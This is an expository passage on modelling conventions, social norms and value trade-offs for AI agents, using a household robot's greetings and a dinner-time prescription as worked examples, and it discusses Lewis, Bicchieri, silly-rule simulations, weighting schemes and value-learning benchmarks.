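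Turiel's criteria do not always occur together, so it seems safer to use the labels "moral" and "conventional" only to suggest initial values for a rule's fields, and to let the designer change each field separately. In the example of the spitting guest, the students thought the hosts could not waive the rule, but the students did not apply it everywhere, so neither label gives the right values for both fields. On Leibo and colleagues' account, "moral" implies a wide scope and a high rank but does not determine who can waive the rule.

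People will also fill in the fields differently. For the rule against eating chicken after a father's death, Shweder's Hindu participants would probably choose a wide scope and no waivers, while his American participants would not include the rule. A robot that serves families from both groups has to record whose answers it is using. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, the scope could also name a role, so that the robot bows when it receives guests but not when it is carrying someone out of a fire.

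A further field could record a rule's grounds, which Southwood considers the decisive feature. If the grounds for confidentiality are that disclosure would harm the user, the robot can extend the rule to a video call that nobody thought to mention. It can also stop bowing when guests no longer expect it, if their expectation is the recorded reason for bowing. With only the rule's scope recorded, the robot would go on bowing in the user's country even after everyone there had switched to shaking hands.

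## Why a convention's value depends on what others do

A designer can give privacy a fixed weight, because a user's medical diagnosis deserves protection even if other people discuss theirs freely. It is harder to set a weight for bowing, because a bow works as a greeting only with people who recognise it as one.

### Lewis's account of convention

The best-known explanation of this difference comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes. Lewis starts with *coordination problems*, situations in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way. Suppose two people want to have dinner together and could go to either of two restaurants. Neither minds which, so each should go wherever the other is going.

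A convention is a regular solution to a coordination problem that keeps coming up. For a regularity *R*, such as bowing in greeting, Lewis sets five conditions:

- everyone conforms to *R*
- everyone expects everyone else to conform
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do
- there is an alternative *R*′, incompatible with *R*, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it

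All of this must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final definition allows a few exceptions, so a custom is still a convention if one rude guest ignores it.

The fourth condition helps explain why conventions last, since nobody gains by being the only person to abandon one. The fifth makes them arbitrary, in that a different greeting would have worked if everyone had used it. Medical privacy doesn't seem to meet this condition, because few patients would be happy to have their diagnoses published just because everyone else's were.

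### Bowing or shaking hands

Suppose a greeting is worth 2 if the robot and the guest both bow, 3 if they shake hands, and 0 if they do different things. The robot has to act before it sees what the guest will do. If a share *p* of guests bow, a bow is worth 2*p* on average and an offered hand is worth 3(1 − *p*). Bowing is better when

2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.6

| Share of guests who bow | Average value of bowing | Average value of offering a hand | Better greeting |
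| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | bow |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | either |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | handshake |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | handshake |

Suppose the designer instead gives each greeting a fixed weight. The robot will then always use the greeting with the higher weight. If that is "shakes hands", it will offer its hand even in a country where everyone bows. No pair of fixed weights therefore gives the right greeting both above and below 0.6.

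The example also shows how an inferior custom can survive. Everyone would be better off shaking hands, but where everyone bows, a person who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2.

A designer can fix this by including other people's behaviour in the description of the state. Sileno and Zurek's values already depend on the state, so if the state includes *p*, the value of bowing is 2*p*, and the model needs no new kind of symbol. The designer could also keep a fixed weight on courtesy, defined as greeting people the way they expect, and let the robot work out which greeting that is. Either way, the robot needs information about other people that it did not need for privacy.

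Waiting to see what the guest does would avoid the problem only if the guest goes first. Lewis's theory covers this situation too. When a phone call cuts out, the two speakers have to coordinate on who calls back, and if both wait, the conversation doesn't resume.

### Bicchieri's account of social norms

Some philosophers think Lewis leaves out an important part of convention. Margaret Gilbert describes a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few members still send them. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention. Gilbert also objects that conventions concern how people should behave, whereas his conditions cover only what they do, expect and prefer. Lewis anticipated this objection and argued that people who expect and prefer conformity will tend to disapprove of anyone who deviates. Gilbert accepts that this may often happen, but says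 a group could satisfy his definition without any disapproval.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri deals with this by separating conventions from social norms. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, she says that a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

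- *Empirical expectations*: they believe that enough other people follow the rule.
- *Normative expectations*: they believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps would punish them for breaking it.

A convention needs only empirical expectations, meaning beliefs about what others will do, because following it is already in each person's interest if others do too. A trader on a stock exchange floor uses the standard hand signals because otherwise nobody will understand her order. Following a social norm usually means giving something up, such as the larger slice of cake, so people are tempted to break it even when others comply. On this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they had the right expectations.

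Bicchieri notes that manners often start as conventions and turn into social norms. She quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel's remark that greeting an acquaintance in the street doesn't prove esteem, but failing to greet them proves the opposite. If guests similarly resent the robot's failure to bow, it has to consider both what they usually do and what they think it ought to do.

### A utility function for norms

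Bicchieri also proposes a formula for how much a person *i* gains from an outcome when a norm is in force. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write it as follows:

*U*ᵢ(*s*) = *π*ᵢ(*s*) − *k*ᵢ · max max {*π*ₘ(*N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ), *s*₋ⱼ) − *π*ₘ(*s*), 0}

- *s* is the combination of everyone's actions.
- *π*ᵢ(*s*) is the material payoff to *i*, such as money or saved effort.
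- *j* is the person who breaks the norm, who may be *i* or someone else.
- *s*₋ⱼ is what everyone except *j* does.
- *N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires of *j*, given what the others do.
- *m* is any person other than *j*, so the expression in braces is how much *m* loses because *j* broke the norm.
- *k*ᵢ, which is zero or more, is how sensitive *i* is to the norm.

The inner "max" picks out the person who loses most, and the outer one ranges over all the situations in which the norm requires something of *j*.

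Suppose two flatmates share a kitchen. If both clean, each gets 2. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0 and the other gets 4. If neither cleans, each gets 1. These payoffs are from Bicchieri's example, a prisoner's dilemma. Without a norm, each does better by not cleaning, whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a norm that each should clean if the other does. If one flatmate leaves the work to the other, the other loses 2, and her own utility falls by *k* times that loss, to 4 − 2*k*. If *k* is greater than 1, this is less than the 2 she would get by cleaning, so she prefers to clean as long as the other does.

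The norm has therefore turned a conflict of interest into a coordination problem like the one about greetings, with its own dividing line. If *k* is 2, cleaning is worth −4 when the other flatmate doesn't clean, and not cleaning is worth 1. She should then clean only if she thinks the chance that the other will clean is above 5/7, or about 0.71. (*The Rules We Live By* gives the line as one half, but these payoffs produce that figure only when *k* is extremely large.)

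The formula does not include the expectations and applies only when they are met. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's later version, from 2015, adds a variable that equals 1 if the person believes that everyone else will follow some rule and 0 if she does not. When it is 0, only her material payoff counts.

The formula measures a violation by what other people lose materially. If a household robot omits a bow and the guest loses nothing material, the penalty is zero however large *k* is. To penalise the omission, the designer would have to count the guest's offence as a loss or add a separate penalty for disapproval.

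### A moral duty that depends on other people

Bicchieri contrasts social norms with moral rules, which demand an unconditional commitment, at least in principle. She would feel repugnance at killing someone even in a world without rules or rights. Her commitment to brushing her teeth is also unconditional, because she would do it even if most people stopped.

| Example | Would she still do it if others stopped? | Would she still do it if nobody thought she ought to? |
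| --- | --- | --- |
| Brushing her teeth | yes | yes |
| Using the traders' hand signals | no | yes |
| Taking only a fair share | no | no |
| Not killing | yes | yes |

So this contrast groups moral rules with personal habits and tastes. Neither the user's taste for strong coffee nor the rule that the diagnosis stays private depends on what the neighbours do. Foot's comparison instead grouped morality with etiquette, because both apply to people who don't care about them. Which kinds of value belong together depends on the question the designer is asking.

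Some duties that look moral fail the test. Suppose the households in a village agree not to water their gardens during a drought so that the well doesn't run dry. A robot that waters its user's garden anyway is taking water from the neighbours, which we would ordinarily consider a moral matter. But if every other household is watering and the well will soon be empty whatever the robot does, it has much less reason to let the garden die.

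David Hume thought that justice in general works like this, because people are bound by its rules only if they expect others to follow them. Bicchieri accepts this and classifies Hume's rules of justice as social norms, adding that many people follow them because they consider others' expectations legitimate. The classification is consistent, but it puts fairness in the same category as table manners, which many people would see as a reason to reject it.

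Describing a moral duty as unconditional doesn't show that moral rules differ from conventions, because manners can be described the same way. The underlying duty here could be described as an unconditional duty to do one's share in any scheme that others keep to, with the villagers' behaviour affecting only whether such a scheme exists. But "greet people as they expect" is also unconditional. As with scope and waivers, the designer should record separately for each rule whether it depends on other people's conduct.

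Bicchieri raises a further doubt about her own contrast, citing testimony from concentration camp survivors and SS officers as evidence that even a commitment to human life can give way where killing is routine. A designer has no reason to copy this human weakness. If the robot's confidentiality rule never refers to what other households do, their gossip cannot weaken it.

### Rules that benefit nobody directly

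In the greeting example, a guest gains something when the robot greets them correctly. Many customs don't seem to help anyone even that much. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these *silly rules*. Following a silly rule, such as a dress code, does not directly benefit anyone else, whereas following an important rule, such as a speed limit, does. They stress that silly rules are not silly to the people who follow them.

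One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of the arrows. They smoke the feathers, which seems to have no practical purpose, and use only dark ones. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows much longer. A robot that learned to make arrows by copying only the useful steps would break the group's rules.

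Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules, which have nothing at stake, help agents learn who enforces rules. They simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom always punish rule-breakers. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim of an outsider and another is a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but both agents still learn whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount of payoff each time to signal that they are punishers. Any agent can leave the group for a payoff of 0, and staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

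The researchers ran 1,000 groups in each of three situations:

| Share of punishers | What agents believe at first | Effect of many silly rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60%, as if from 50 observations | they add costs, and the group is more likely to shrink or collapse |
| 60% | 60%, as if from 2 observations | if signalling is cheap, the group is more likely to survive |
| 40% | 60%, as if from 2 observations | if signalling is cheap, members leave a failing group sooner |

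In the middle case, a single bystander who doesn't punish lowers an agent's estimate from 60% to 40%, so the agent may leave a group worth staying in. If nine out of ten rules are silly, the agent sees ten bystanders for every important interaction and can correct its estimate at little risk. About 75% of these groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising.

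These benefits depend on silly rules placing little burden on those who follow them. In the simulations with 40% punishers, signalling led to a loss of 0.0005, compared with a gain or loss of 1 from an important rule. Bowing may be a similarly small burden, but footbinding, which Bicchieri discusses as a custom that became a condition of marriage in China, was a much heavier one.

### The taboo experiment

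*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) tested a related idea on agents that learn by trial and error. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, collect berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it collects are worth only 1 point each. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which berry caused the loss.

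Any agent could zap another, but the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed colour, which only the other agents could see, and an attacker that zapped this agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third set added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

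Agents did better with a taboo on poisonous berries than with no taboo, and better still when a harmless berry was taboo as well. This is surprising because even a justified punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, the value of five berries. Köster and colleagues explain that spotting and zapping an offender is the same skill for every taboo. The pointless taboo gave agents more practice, and their better enforcement taught them sooner to avoid the poisonous berries.

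Because the researchers chose the taboos themselves and rewarded agents for enforcing them, the experiment shows how a pointless rule can help a group that already has it, but not how such a rule arises. *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, a 2025 study of human participants, suggests one way a norm can arise. The first people in a chain learned that an action was unwise, such as eating poisonous berries, and passed the lesson on. Over time, more people left out the reason and just said things like "Don't eat the purple berries!" Without the explanation, learners in the fourth generation concluded that the action was forbidden and deserved punishment, rather than just unwise. A household robot could likewise mistake a user's tip about which cups chip easily for a prohibition, unless it also stores the reason.

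For a modeller, this research means that a custom can matter even if each instance of it is worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an AI system that treats all enforced rules alike will make two errors. It will expect speed limits to vary between places as freely as dress codes do. And when it can't follow every rule, it will cut back equally on all of them instead of keeping the important ones and compromising on the others.

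### Whether language models can pick up a new custom

In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer answers difficult exam questions alongside two other language models that share a hidden norm, such as using a certain symbol or replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning. *Reading the Room* uses 48 such norms, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

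A newcomer that could remember only its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model. Adding a component that edits each answer to fit the group's norms helped considerably. But when one member also had a habit that nobody enforced, the newcomer tended to copy that too.

The next test made copying harder by limiting answers to 200 words and giving group members habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in similar experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying is harder. The models did not become more selective, and the best one, Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its norm-following. The norms were odder than most real customs, and the newcomer was a small model, so a household robot might do better with greetings. Still, the result suggests that designers shouldn't rely on a language model to tell a custom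 from a habit.

### What a model needs in order to represent conventions

The robot needs beliefs about what other people do and, for social norms, what they think it ought to do. Behaviour alone can be a poor guide to these expectations. Bicchieri describes how the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. People may also follow a custom that most of them privately dislike, because each believes the others approve of it.

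Those beliefs have to be about a particular reference group. If 80% of the country bows but only 30% of the user's colleagues do, the robot should offer a colleague its hand. The same rule's status can also vary between groups. Bicchieri points out that casual dress on Fridays is optional in an ordinary office, whereas a gang may punish a member who wears the wrong clothes.

Sanctions affect which greeting is better. Suppose guests who bow are offended by an outstretched hand, and this reduces the payoff to the robot's user by 1. Offering a hand is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, and bowing becomes better when *p* is above 0.5 instead of 0.6. The robot may also have to learn how people express disapproval. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the informal rules about punishment *metanorms* and notes that they vary substantially between societies.

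Finally, the robot has to revise its beliefs when the custom changes. Suppose it has met 100 guests who all bowed, and from then on everyone offers a hand. If it estimates *p* from all its past guests, it will go on bowing until it has met 67 new ones. If it counts only the last ten guests, it will switch to shaking hands after five, but five visitors from abroad could then mislead it. How many guests it should count depends on how fast customs change, which the robot would also have to estimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that AI systems trained to use judgement should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances than those trained to follow fixed rules. A rule that refers to guests' current expectations has some of the same flexibility, as long as the robot's estimate of them is up to date.

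Practical goals need much less of this:

| Addition | Greeting a guest | Making coffee quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about what others do | always | only if others get in the way, as in a queue |
| Beliefs about what others think one ought to do | if a wrong greeting offends | no |
| Reference group | yes | no |
| Sanctions | yes | only as an ordinary cost, such as a fine |
| Revision | when expectations change | when the facts or the user's wishes change |

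Even when a practical goal depends on what other people do, copying them may not help achieve it. A robot fetching coffee beans needs to know which road most drivers take so that it can use a different one. Fashion is an exception. Bicchieri notes that most women would not have started wearing miniskirts in the 1960s if they hadn't sensed that miniskirts were now "in". If the user's taste in clothes follows fashion in this way, the robot needs a reference group to choose an outfit, even though nobody would blame the user for wearing something else.

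## Trading moral, social and practical values against one another

Suppose the household robot is serving dinner when a message arrives that its user's prescription is ready. The user won't need the medicine until tomorrow, so collecting it early is merely convenient. The robot has three options, which its model scores from 0 to 10 on a moral, a social and a practical value:

| Option | Privacy | Courtesy | Speed |
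| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: finish serving, then go to the pharmacy | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B: leave in the middle of the soup without a word | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| C: accept a late guest's offer to pick it up on his way | 4 | 9 | 10 |

Option C is the fastest and most courteous, but the guest will see what the medicine is for. Whether its speed can make up for this depends on how the model combines the scores.

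| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy alone | 9 | 9 | 4 | A or B |
| Equal weights (total score) | 19 | 20 | 23 | C |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 6.8 | B |
| Lexical priority: privacy, courtesy, speed | wins on courtesy | loses on courtesy | loses on privacy | A |
| Privacy of at least 6, then courtesy plus speed | 10 | 11 | excluded | B |
| Thresholds of 6, 4 and 3 | too slow | too rude | not private enough | none |

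### What each method assumes

If a designer models only privacy, a polite exit and a rude one tie, and the robot would have to choose between them at random. The robot therefore needs the other values too, even if the designer never wants them to override privacy.

Adding up the scores assumes that a point is worth the same on every scale, but the designer chose what a point means on each one. If the designer had scored privacy from 0 to 20, doubling each option's privacy score, the totals would be 28, 29 and 27, and the robot would choose B instead of C.

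Barez and Torr's *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) presents an early formal model that averages values with equal weights. In its example, a car follows one of two rules, "always drive slowly" or "drive fast when it is safe". On a scale from −1 to 1, the slow rule scores 0 for safety and the fast rule about −0.22, because driving fast can lead to an unsafe state and then an accident. The paper does not calculate efficiency, but the fast rule would score higher overall if it improved efficiency by more than about 0.22 compared with the slow one. A large enough practical gain would therefore outweigh the greater risk of accidents.

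Unequal weights set an exchange rate between values, so with weights of 0.5 for privacy and 0.3 for speed, one point of privacy is worth five-thirds of a point of speed. Going from the slowest possible option to the fastest would therefore make up for losing six points of privacy. C loses to B with these weights, but it would win if its privacy score were 6 instead of 4.

Balanced options also tend to lose under weighted sums. Suppose one option scores 10 for courtesy and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for courtesy and 10 for speed, and a third scores 4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided options always gets at least 5, while the balanced one gets 4. A designer who wants the robot to be neither very rude nor very slow needs a minimum score for each value or a different formula.

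Under lexical priority, no gain in courtesy or speed can make up for any loss of privacy, however small. If B scored 9.1 on privacy, the robot would choose it and abruptly leave its guests to gain a tenth of a point. The order of the lower-ranked values matters too, since ranking speed above courtesy would change the choice from A to B.

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, show how to get almost the same result from a weighted sum. The designer ranks *k* norms from most to least important, scores each from 0 to 1, and picks the smallest difference worth counting, β. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the designer calculates the others from the bottom up:

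*w*ᵢ₋₁ = (*w*ᵢ + … + *w*ₖ + 1) / β

An improvement of β on one norm then outweighs everything the norms below it could add. For the dinner, dividing the scores by 10 and setting β to 0.1 gives weights of 220 for privacy, 20 for courtesy and 1 for speed. The totals are 214.2 for A, 204.8 for B and 107 for C, so A wins, as it does under lexical priority. This version is less sensitive to tiny differences. If B's privacy score rose to 9.1, its total would be 207, and the robot would still choose A.

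Rosen and colleagues built 98 test problems around such rankings, all variations on the trolley problem. In one, an agent can do nothing while a trolley kills five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one person to their death to save the five. Their formula favours diverting the trolley if a norm against personally harming someone ranks above minimising harm, and pushing the person if the ranking is reversed. The agent receives a separate reward for its practical aim of reaching a particular square quickly, and this reward does not count towards the moral score.

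To require a privacy score of at least 6, the designer must know how much privacy is enough. This minimum rules out C however fast it is, but any privacy above 6 has no effect on the choice. The robot would therefore prefer a new option with scores of 6, 5 and 7 to B, giving up three points of privacy for a net gain of one point in courtesy and speed. Also including privacy in the total would prevent this, because B would then have 20 points and the new option 18.

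If all three values have thresholds, as in Wyner and colleagues' model, the robot has no acceptable option, even though A and B each miss a threshold by only one point. This method assumes that slowness can rule out an option just as a breach of privacy can, even when nobody needs the medicine until tomorrow.

### Norms as limits, values as objectives

In Sileno and Zurek's framework, published in November 2026, norms are limits and values are objectives to maximise within those limits. In the dinner example, "privacy of at least 6" could be a norm, with courtesy plus speed as the objective.

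The framework assigns decisions about weights and conflicts to *roles*, such as parent, teacher or researcher. A role *k* has three parts:

ρₖ = (*N*ₖ, Γₖ, θₖ)

Here *N*ₖ is the role's set of norms, Γₖ is the function that combines its values into one number, and θₖ decides which norms give way when they conflict. An agent with several roles also has a composite role *r*, which includes all their norms and combines their ways of weighing values. Sileno and Zurek compare this higher-level weighing to practical wisdom. Their central equation then applies to the composite role as a whole:

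*a*\*(*s*) ∈ arg max *v*\*ᵣ(*s*, *a*), subject to (*s*, *a*) ∈ *AR*ᵣ

The agent still takes the acceptable action with the highest combined value, but the composite role now determines both the acceptable region *AR*ᵣ and the combined value *v*\*ᵣ. An agent without norms maximises its values. If it has norms but no values, it may take any action the norms allow.

At dinner, the robot is both a waiter and a carer. Suppose the carer's confidentiality norm rules out C. As a waiter, the robot gives courtesy a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, so A scores 6.8 and B scores 4. As a carer, it reverses the weights, so A scores 3.2 and B scores 7. If the two roles count equally, B scores higher, at 5.5 to A's 5. If the waiter role counts for 60%, A scores higher, at 5.36 to 5.2. The equation is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on how the composite role weights the other two. Sileno and Zurek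 leave that weighting open, and they describe their formal model as a sketch.

Suppose instead that the thresholds of 6, 4 and 3 are all norms. No option is then acceptable, so the robot has to use its values to decide which norm to set aside on this occasion. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, B is the best option, so the robot would suspend the norm on courtesy. It can't avoid this choice by doing nothing, because Sileno and Zurek count inaction as a decision.

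They also propose a less strict use of thresholds, to judge whether an agent can endorse an obligation that a group imposes on it. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets the agent's threshold on every value, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. Obligations to do A, B or C would each be weakly acceptable, because each action meets two of the three thresholds.

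### What recasting loses

A designer can turn objectives into norms, or norms into objectives, but Sileno and Zurek point out that the two are not equivalent in practice. Replacing scores with a threshold, for example, loses the ranking among the options that pass. A designer could instead oblige the agent to take the best action in each state, which at dinner might be "leave at once". But if the door were locked, the robot would have no instructions, whereas the original scores would lead it to A. An agent that keeps its values can also update its assessment as it observes what happens.

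Conversely, a designer can turn norms into an objective by having the agent minimise violations. Each option violates exactly one of the three thresholds, so being slow, being rude and exposing the diagnosis would tie. To break the tie, the designer would have to specify how bad each violation is, which means using weights again.

In this framework, a limit need not be moral. Sileno and Zurek's norms include legal and social rules, but also "individual-sourced norms", such as habits, instincts and learned dispositions. The agent is committed to all of them as hard constraints. If the robot has a habit of finishing one task before starting another, that habit could rule out B just as confidentiality rules out C. The central equation does not distinguish habits from other norms, so a designer who wants habits to give way first has to add a priority among the norms.

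### Which values should be limits

It may seem natural to make moral values limits and all other values objectives. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give some support for part of this idea. Drawing on recent philosophy, they explain that actions can be good or bad to a degree, whereas "right" and "wrong" do not come in degrees. How good an action is also depends on the alternatives, but whether it is wrong does not. Limits and objectives differ in the same way, since C fails the privacy limit whatever the alternatives, but B is the best choice only if no alternative is better.

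However, people use both "right" and "wrong" and "good" and "bad" for moral questions. Telling guests about the diagnosis is wrong, and cheering up a lonely guest is good, but there is no obvious minimum amount of cheering up the robot must do. Some moral values therefore work better as objectives than as limits. Some philosophers would also reject the contrast between right and good, because they think the right action is the best one available. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that their account is simplified and that experts disagree.

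Practical values can need limits too. Politeness cannot make up for a robot's battery running out on the way to the pharmacy, so it makes sense to require enough charge for the trip.

A limit is better justified when one person would bear the loss and another would get the gain. Option C saves the user time but exposes the user's own diagnosis, so the user is entitled to accept the trade, and the robot should ask the user when possible. If the prescription belonged to a guest, the user's convenience would not justify revealing it. The designer could make the guest's privacy a limit that only the guest can lift.

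It also matters whether a loss can be undone. A late collection wastes an hour or so, but the guest can't forget what he has learned. If the designer isn't sure how heavily to weight privacy, a limit is safer, because a wrong weight could do permanent harm.

Sileno and Zurek's account suggests a further reason, which is that people can usually see straight away whether an agent's conduct follows a rule, while the effects of its actions may be delayed, uncertain or hard to trace back to them. The user could check a log to see whether the robot ever named the medicine, but could not easily find out how much the guests had guessed. Sileno and Zurek also describe law as setting minimum levels of value that people are expected to maintain, whether or not they care about the value itself.

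For the dinner, these reasons favour treating privacy as a limit that the user can lift, and courtesy and speed as objectives. Courtesy might also have a low minimum to rule out insults. If the medicine were an inhaler for someone struggling to breathe, delay would need a limit as well.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

The designer still has to find weights for the objectives. Surveys can provide them but require a lot of human work. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose inferring the weights from what people do.

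They use a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, a model of how actions lead from one state to another, in which each action earns a separate reward for each value. An agent's *value system* is a set of weights for combining these rewards. The method has two steps:

1. Experts compare pairs of action sequences on one value at a time, and say how much better one is than the other. A neural network learns a reward for each value from these comparisons.
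2. The program observes how an agent behaves. It adjusts the weights until an agent using them would visit the same states and take the same actions about equally often.

In the introductory example, a driver chooses between a short route through the city and a longer one on the motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency is twice as important as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency.

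Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. If the designer measured fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the same weights would favour the city. Calling one value "twice as important" as another therefore has no meaning until the designer has fixed the scales.

They tested the method on two simulations. In one, Firefighters, an agent responds to a fire in a tall building, for example by evacuating people or containing the fire. Its values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). The program learned the rewards from 10,000 comparisons and recovered the agents' weights to within 0.002.

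In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, which has 714 segments. The values are sustainability (using little fuel), comfort and efficiency (saving time). The program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but it did not always find the right weights. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes.

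With the wrong weights, the program still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between randomly chosen routes. The error hardly matters for predicting a route, but an explanation based on those weights would falsely state that the driver cares about fuel.

All the simulated agents used weighted sums, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work on people who follow limits. In the dinner example, someone with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 chooses B, but so does someone who requires privacy of at least 6 and then maximises courtesy plus speed. An observer can't tell them apart until they face a different choice, such as (9, 3, 3) against (5, 9, 9). The first person prefers the second option by 7 to 6, while the other rejects it because its privacy is below 6. A program that assumes everyone uses weights could therefore wrongly conclude from the first dinner that the person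 with the limit would accept less privacy than that in exchange for enough courtesy or speed.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present their work as a way to align agents with ethical principles and moral values, but not all the values they use are moral. Proximity is clearly a moral value and sustainability arguably is, while comfort and efficiency are practical, and professionalism is a standard that comes with a role. Their formal definition of values, "abstract concepts that guide behaviour", covers all of these.

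They assume that agents choose mainly by their values, and consider other factors, such as individual needs and goals, only to break ties. The designer's decision to call speed a value or a goal therefore changes what the robot does at the dinner. If speed is a value, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 lead to B. If speed is a goal, the robot compares the options only on privacy and courtesy, and A wins by 6.1 to 5.1.

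*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, extends the approach to groups. It assumes that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but weight the values differently. The program sorts the members into clusters and learns one set of weights for each cluster.

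In one of its simulations, a car has three values: achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The 28 simulated agents weighted these values in 14 different ways. The program sorted the agents into four to six clusters, and the weights of an agent's cluster matched its own preferences in about 91% of comparisons on average. An earlier algorithm reached 89% with more clusters. In Firefighters, the program reached 97% and the earlier algorithm 92%.

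Every value in this model has a weight above zero and there are no separate limits, so a large enough gain in achievement or comfort can make up for some loss of pedestrian safety. The clusters differ only in how large the gain has to be. This faithfully describes agents who make such trades, but a designer might not want a real car to copy them.

### Deep values and surface preferences

Language models can also learn values from examples of people's choices. The Roadworld problem then arises in a more general form, since the same choices may fit several explanations. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which explanation models adopt. In one example, the user of a healthcare assistant always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. The assistant should learn to recommend doctors who explain things well, but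 it might learn to recommend family doctors instead.

The benchmark uses 11 "deep values". Six are moral duties from W. D. Ross's list, such as justice and not doing harm, and five are social values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and benevolence. It pairs these with 20 "shallow preferences", such as formal or informal address. A test has two stages:

| Stage | One option | The other option |
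| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | not doing harm, formal address (the user always picks this) | justice, informal address |
| Test question | not doing harm, informal address | justice, formal address |

The model gets 5, 20 or 40 examples in its prompt and predicts the user's next choice without further training. Picking the option with the user's deep value counts as a success, so guessing would give a success rate of 0.5.

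Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, and collected 104,725 answers. The average rate was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 0.40, and GPT-4.1 mini lowest, at 0.23. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to follow the deep value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

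A low rate is not necessarily a mistake, because the examples support both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the deep value isn't always reasonable. They checked their materials with people, who matched each option to its value and preference 98% of the time. But they told participants which values and preferences to look for, so the checks don't show how often people would work out the value for themselves. The 0.33 is the most worrying result, because the instructions had made clear which explanation to use.

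The distinction between deep and shallow also differs from the distinction between moral and other values. Tradition, a social value, had the highest rate, at 0.51. Formal address counts as shallow, but for a household robot it can be a matter of courtesy, so a robot that notices and follows its user's preference for it may have learned a social value correctly.

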